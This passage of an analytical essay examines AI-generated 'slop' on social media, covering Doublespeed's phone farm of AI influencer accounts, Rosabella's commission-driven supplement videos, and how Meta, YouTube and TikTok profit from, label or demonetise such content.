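Two months later, a hacker who had gained control of the phone farm provided better evidence than the founder's claims. He put the farm at around 1,100 phones in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Doublespeed Hack Reveals What Its AI-Generated Accounts Are Promoting*. He also gave 404 Media a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were promoting products, according to Wilkins in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*. (The headline wrongly names Instagram; the article is about TikTok accounts.) Most of the accounts promoting products did not disclose that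 their posts were advertisements, which breaks TikTok's terms and US advertising rules. The products included language-learning apps, dating apps, a Bible app and supplements. One account, under the name Chloe Davis, had published some 200 posts in which an AI-generated woman promoted a massage roller.

The hack confirmed that Doublespeed had a working phone farm and was using it to promote real products. It also suggests the business was smaller than its website described, with hundreds of accounts instead of "thousands", though the list of accounts may have been incomplete. The phones and accounts are not evidence that anyone bought the promoted products, such as a massage roller.

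In spring 2026 a hacker got into Doublespeed's system again and tried to make the accounts publish memes calling a16z the "antichrist", 404 Media reported. The hacker claimed to have been able to post from 573 accounts, according to AI-Radar's *Attack on Doublespeed*, a summary of that article. That would be more than in December, if the two figures count the same thing.

Doublespeed did not reply to Maiberg in October or, according to 404 Media, in December. After the second intrusion, Lakhani confirmed that someone had gained access through an older system for queuing posts. He said that the company had since secured it and that no unauthorized posts had gone out. Lakhani announced the business on X as a "vc-backed bot farm" and told New York Magazine that he had "no problem leaning into the dystopian feeling of our company" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups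 Is Nihilism*). But he said on the company's Discord server that Doublespeed does not support "political efforts".

Doublespeed was then operating only on TikTok, which did not respond to Maiberg's October questions. Neither did Meta or X. Reddit said that the service would violate its terms. Meta also did not immediately answer questions about Marc Andreessen, who sits on its board and co-founded the firm that backs Doublespeed.

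By July 2026 the company claimed a waiting list of about 6,000 businesses, but people still had to help run its accounts. A waiting list is weaker evidence of demand than paying clients, particularly for a company whose founder credits its dystopian image for the attention it has received.

### Rosabella and sales on commission

Koebler described another arrangement in July 2026, in 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*. The supplement brand Rosabella sells through TikTok Shop, which lets viewers buy a product from a link on a video. The brand relied on independent video makers rather than rented fake accounts, and the makers earned a commission when someone bought through their link.

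One of them, a New Zealander called Harry Chang, made a video about a supposed Nigerian secret for a clean liver. He took the script from another account, changed it slightly, and used an AI-generated woman on a stage to present it. The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang says it made him $67,420, or about $52 per thousand views. At the hypothetical payout rate of $1 per thousand, the same views would have earned $1,300. This comparison relies on Chang's own figure, which might be the value of the sales rather than his commission. Even if he kept only a tenth of it, he would have earned about five times as much as from payouts.

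Chang prefers to sell health products to older Americans. He makes his AI-generated speakers look old too, because he thinks buyers trust people their own age. Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry, told Koebler that the men behind these videos could have sold anything and chose supplements because the market has so little oversight. For its own investigation, which Nutritional Outlook dates to July 21, 2026, the New York Times reviewed hundreds of AI-generated supplement advertisements. According to a transcript in Marketing Magazine, its reporters interviewed a 71-year-old retired truck driver with an autoimmune disease who saw advertisements for Rosabella on Facebook and ordered from it, hoping to relieve her joint pain and fatigue.

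While 404 Media was reporting on Doublespeed, Rosabella said that it used neither Doublespeed nor "any AI-generated accounts" to promote its products, and that its popularity came from real customers and creators. Koebler's evidence makes the denial about AI-generated accounts hard to accept. Rosabella's founder, who goes by Luca Washenko, appeared in a recruitment video as one of its "lead coaches" and said that the brand had paid makers over $400,000 in a month. At a meetup, he called Chang onto the stage and gave him a Rolex. A job listing from Washenko's company asked for an editor who could produce ten AI videos a day. None of this shows that Rosabella was a client of Doublespeed, so that part of the denial may well be true.

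Humann, a competing seller of beetroot supplements, sued Ambrosia Brands in February 2026 over its marketing of Rosabella. Humann alleges that the brand coached video makers in a private Discord channel and that they produced hundreds of misleading videos, many with invented doctors. Ambrosia responded in court that Humann had not plausibly shown that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what other people posted. Koebler thought it was unclear whether the marketing was illegal or whether a competitor could win such a case. Commissions make the dispute harder to settle because a brand can profit from a false claim that someone else made and posted.

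## Why platforms tolerate or promote slop

Platforms could make nearly all of these businesses harder to run, because slop makers depend on recommendation algorithms to show their posts to strangers. 404 Media argues that platforms have done so little because they benefit from slop. In its account, engagement brings in advertising money, and recommendation algorithms reward whatever holds attention, which some slop does. Moderation, meanwhile, costs money. Meta and Google also make AI generators themselves, so they want people to post AI content.

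### Time spent and advertising

Most of this argument appears in 404 Media's *Zuckerberg*, an article about Meta's call with investors in October 2024. According to the article, Meta's algorithm fills people's feeds with posts from strangers because this increases engagement and time on the site. Meta credited the system with raising time spent by 8% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. Meta depends on advertising, so its incentive to show people these posts is well documented.

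The second step is partly an inference, because the percentages cover all recommended posts, including those that people made without AI. If a viewer watches 20 seconds of slop instead of 20 seconds of a human's video, Meta gets no extra time to show them ads. It gains only if slop holds people longer than the posts it replaces, or fills feeds that would otherwise run short. Meta could check this in its own records, but outsiders can't work it out from the view counts of a few viral posts.

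Meta's ranking software also uses signals other than attention. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a prediction of how long someone will keep watching reels after opening one, a prediction of whether they would click "Interested", and a quality rating from a language model. How much the last two limit slop depends on the weight Meta gives them.

Evidence about the cost of moderation is indirect. Meta has been shifting moderation to automated systems, and Harrison Dupré notes that employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the result was a "mess". Meta disputed this and said its AI had helped. The shift may be meant to save money, but a company with more posts than people could review would also automate.

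Meta's income is easiest to trace in the ads for fake-nude apps that Maiberg reported on in April 2024, because the advertisers paid Meta directly. The ads ran on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger from April 10 to 20, according to Stanley, and Meta deleted them after the article appeared. Ordinary slop earns Meta money only through the time viewers spend on it, so the profit is much harder to measure.

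### The platforms' own generators

404 Media's evidence for the last step comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the October 2024 call, he told investors that Meta would add "a whole new category of content", which AI would generate, summarize or assemble from existing material. Hays (2024) first reported the remark in *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*. A year later, Zuckerberg said social media had had two eras, the first made up of posts from friends and the second adding posts from creators. AI would now add "yet another huge corpus of content", according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*. He gave the example of Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated content, where users had already generated more than 20 billion images.

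During a year of reporting on AI slop, 404 Media had already concluded that Meta "actively likes" the bizarre AI spam on its platforms, and it took the 2024 call as confirmation. Zuckerberg's words support a weaker claim. He said he wanted AI to make people's feeds better, and a company can promote its own generator while regarding other people's AI spam as a nuisance. But his plans do give Meta a strong reason not to ban AI content in general, since a ban would cover the output of its own products. A ban would also be hard to reconcile with Meta's advertising business, where more than a million advertisers were already using its generative tools to make over 15 million advertisements a month.

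Meta has withdrawn some AI products and features after they made people angry. In January 2025 it removed 28 AI personas launched in 2023, after users found they could not block them, but it said it would keep promoting AI content, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). In July 2026 it introduced an image generator, Muse Image, that let people put an Instagram account into a picture by tagging it. Creators and industry groups objected (Tubefilter, 2026), and Meta then withdrew the tagging. Public Instagram users still had to opt out to stop others from remixing their posts with AI, according to Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*.

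### "Unable or unwilling"

Maiberg and his colleagues have accused Meta at least three times of being "unable or unwilling" to control AI content: over the fake-nude advertisements in April 2024, over AI pimping that November and over the fake celebrity scandals in January 2026. The phrase leaves open which is true, and the difference matters because better detection would help only if Meta can't find the material.

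The main evidence that Meta tolerates slop is that it removes material once a reporter asks about it. In April 2024 it deleted two AI-generated influencers without comment after 404 Media sent it links. In January 2026 it removed some of the celebrity videos Maiberg had flagged, again without comment. Instagram also removed 21 of 23 accounts after Indicator's reporter sent a list. The 23 accounts showed invented models wearing a gambling site's logo and had more than 2 million followers in total.

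Such cases show that the material broke the rules and that Meta could delete it within days. They are weaker evidence of how much Meta misses, because reporters rarely write about posts that Meta has already removed. One account in the April 2024 investigation, with more than 100,000 followers, disappeared before the reporter had contacted Meta.

But some of the accounts should have been easy to find. The invented women in the celebrity scandals were not labeled as AI-generated on Instagram, but their profiles linked to Fanvue pages where they were, 404 Media reported. The profile of an influencer with three breasts and more than 844,000 followers also linked to such a page. Meta could have identified these accounts by following the links, without analyzing any images. One of the celebrity videos had 14.5 million views, so Meta would have found it even by reviewing only its most popular posts.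 In these cases "unwilling", in the sense of not making much effort, seems the better explanation.

Detection is harder when a maker leaves no such trail. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has predicted that it will be more practical to "fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. Mosseri has an interest in lowering expectations, but his prediction is plausible because generators are improving. Koebler also seems to lean towards the view that platforms are unable to police slop. In a post that Stanley quotes, he called content moderation "hard" and said Meta was regularly failing to find obviously illegal material unless a journalist sent a link.

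### Violent AI videos

The clearest case of YouTube removing a channel after a press inquiry is Woman Shot A.I. The channel opened on June 20, 2025 and published 27 nearly photorealistic videos of a man shooting a woman as she begs for her life. The videos had more than 175,000 views when 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* appeared. A watermark showed that the owner had made them with Veo, a video generator from Google, which also owns YouTube.

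404 Media could not confirm whether YouTube had run ads on the videos. Even at a generous $10 per thousand views, ads would have brought in $1,750 in total. The owner claimed to have ten Veo accounts, which cost about $300 a month each, or $3,000 in total, "just to have fun". If that is true, Google probably earned more from selling him Veo than it could have earned from ads on his videos. Both sums are trivial for Google, so profit is a poor explanation for why the channel stayed up.

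YouTube said it terminated the channel because the owner was evading an earlier termination, so it had already been willing to remove him but had failed to keep him out. A Google spokesperson said that the company's generators follow users' prompts and that it works to enforce its policies on their use. This doesn't explain why Veo generated the videos of shootings, which 404 Media says it should have refused to do.

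A profit motive is even harder to find in two other stories. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on X and TikTok that posted videos made with OpenAI's generator. One X account had posted dozens, most about ten seconds long. OpenAI owns neither platform, so X and TikTok were not promoting their own generator, and a few dozen short clips could hardly affect their advertising income. 404 Media treats the case mainly as a failure by AI companies to enforce their rules against violent content.

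404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder* reports that people used the video generator Runway to make footage of real murders look like scenes from the animated Minions films. This seems to have made the videos harder for platforms to recognize. 404 Media saw platforms remove many of them, but others stayed on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X until the reporters asked about them. The platforms were trying to remove the videos and missing some, which looks much more like inability than unwillingness.

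### Labels and payment rules

Since 2024, Meta has mostly responded to AI content by labeling it. In an April 2024 blog post that it sent to 404 Media, Meta said it would start labeling AI-generated content in May and, in July, stop removing posts that broke only its manipulated video policy.

On August 31, 2026, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and said it would stop recommending profiles that show an AI-generated person without the label. Owners can restore their reach by adding the label or appealing successfully, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, noted that Instagram was not cracking down on other kinds of slop.

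In December Meta extended the penalty to individual realistic posts. Hutchinson (2026) explained in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram had already required labels on these posts, so the change was in enforcement. Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right", and people can ask it to review a decision.

Instagram's stated reason for the profile label is that people dislike following someone who seems human and then learning otherwise. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* also mentions pressure from regulators. New European Union rules on labeling AI content took effect on August 2, four weeks before Instagram's announcement, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

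These rules restrict deception but not how much people post. Someone who labels an invented woman can post her as often as before with no loss of reach, and someone who posts mushroom houses has nothing to label. The incentive argument would predict roughly this from a company that wants AI content in its feeds but does not want users to feel cheated. In a July 2026 interview quoted in The Verge's *Instagram’s Adam Mosseri*, Mosseri said, "I don’t think we should filter out AI content", but thought that Instagram should tell people what is AI.

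YouTube has relied more on withholding money. In July 2025 it said it would act against mass-produced videos, and a year later it named three kinds of content that can cost a channel its payments. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026) lists them as mass-produced videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos with AI personas on sensitive subjects. Southern's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026) reports that YouTube called this a clarification of existing rules. Pal's *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* (2026) presents the purpose as protecting viewers' feeds and advertisers' money. If advertisers do object to appearing beside slop, it could cost a platform income, which would partly reverse the first step of 404 Media's argument.

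TikTok has said less to 404 Media. TikTok's terms forbid undisclosed advertising, but it took a hacker to expose Doublespeed's accounts. The platform did not answer Maiberg's earlier questions about the company.

### Whether users see less slop

YouTube's 2025 rule had little visible effect at first, and none of the people 404 Media interviewed for its article on AI-generated "boring history" videos had noticed any change. One of them, a human narrator known as The French Whisperer, said his views had fallen by about 60% in the previous six to twelve months. He had gained 100 to 200 subscribers a day until 2024, but now gained almost none. Like Elaina St James, he could not tell how much of the decline was due to competition from AI. Pete, who runs the channel Ancient Americas, thought most of the AI videos got few views, but the largest AI channel in the article had 614,000 subscribers.

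The network of war-news channels that DFRLab described in March 2026, which had nearly two billion views, also kept publishing after the rule. On January 2, one of its channels posted a video claiming that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Some of the network's views may date from before the rule, so the total doesn't measure how well YouTube enforced it.

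YouTube has since terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. It was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. Sixteen is few compared with the 278 slop-only channels in Kapwing's survey. Human creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. Stricter enforcement would probably hit more of them, which gives YouTube a reason other than profit to be cautious.

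Withholding payment can change what creators do, though perhaps not for long. YouTube suspended two channels that published fake AI movie trailers, and their owners corrected the problems to get back into its payout program. According to a spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*, they broke the rules again "once monetizing again", so YouTube terminated both channels. The owners seem to have expected YouTube to stop checking.

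It is too early to judge Meta's latest rules. Instagram began looking for unlabeled profiles only in the weeks after August 31, and the December rule is a few days old. The AI-altered comedian Tiffany Sloane gained her following during that rollout, although a labeled account could have grown just as fast. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) reported that earlier in the summer, Instagram and TikTok accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers posted AI-generated videos of teenagers being bullied for selling Christian clothing, with links to buy the clothes.

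A proper test would take the same measurement before and after a rule change. Kapwing's new-account test would work if someone used several accounts on each platform. Kapwing took each measurement only once, so its results can't show a trend.

### Peak AI slop

After Spotify said in 2026 that it would tag AI-generated artists and not promote them, Maiberg wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that this "might be a sign that we’re approaching peak AI slop". By "peak" he meant the point at which people and platforms begin to reject AI content algorithmically, not the point at which there is the most of it. Platforms could detect slop and limit its spread. Viewers could click on it less and leave it sooner, and the algorithm would adjust.

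Music offers the best support so far. Tidal, another streaming service, imposed a strict ban on AI music in late November 2026. A week later, Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, reported that YouTube planned to stop paying for such music and to add tools to flag it. Instagram has rejected only unlabeled AI content.

Maiberg's report on CGTrader, an online shop for 3D models, comes closest to measuring rejection by users. One in six models that people now upload there is AI-generated, but AI models bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue, according to 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*. In a survey, 20% of buyers said they had tried AI models and found them not good enough, while 5% said they worked well. CGTrader ranks models partly by sales and buyers' ratings, so a model that nobody wants should sink in its search results, which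 is close to the process Maiberg had in mind.

The gap is probably smaller than it appears from those figures. The one-in-six figure covers only new uploads, whereas the revenue comes from a catalog of more than two million models, most of them presumably uploaded before CGTrader began accepting AI models about a year earlier. Older models have had longer to collect ratings and regular buyers. Lower prices also explain part of the gap. AI models made up 2.6% of sales (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*) but about 1.1% of revenue, so the average AI model sold for less than half as much as the average human-made one.

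A shop is also a much harsher test of AI content than a feed. People who buy a model for 3D printing quickly find out if it breaks. Watching a spider turn into a giraffe is free, and the algorithm counts the viewing time whether the viewer was delighted or appalled. People can therefore refuse to buy AI content and still produce the engagement that spreads it.

Some people also like slop. Zuckerberg told investors that users were returning to Vibes and that use was growing every week, and Mosseri thinks people who love AI content should be able to have a feed that is "just AI town". Both men have a product to promote, but there is also independent evidence. Rogelberg describes a 2025 Stanford study of an online marketplace with human and AI-generated art, in which participants gravitated towards the AI images. But in a Pew survey, half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning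 that AI had made it. The two findings are compatible if people enjoy AI images until they learn that AI made them. If so, Meta's labels could reduce slop more than their narrow scope suggests, provided that viewers who like a labeled post less also scroll past it.

Ryan Broderick, who writes the newsletter Garbage Day, argues in *An AI-generated internet is boring actually* (2026) that posts matter to people because another person chose to share them, and that if AI content takes over, many "will just stop logging on". That would hurt the platforms' income, but it would not produce the peak Maiberg describes, at least at first, because the people who disliked slop most would leave first and the algorithm would keep learning from those who stayed to watch.
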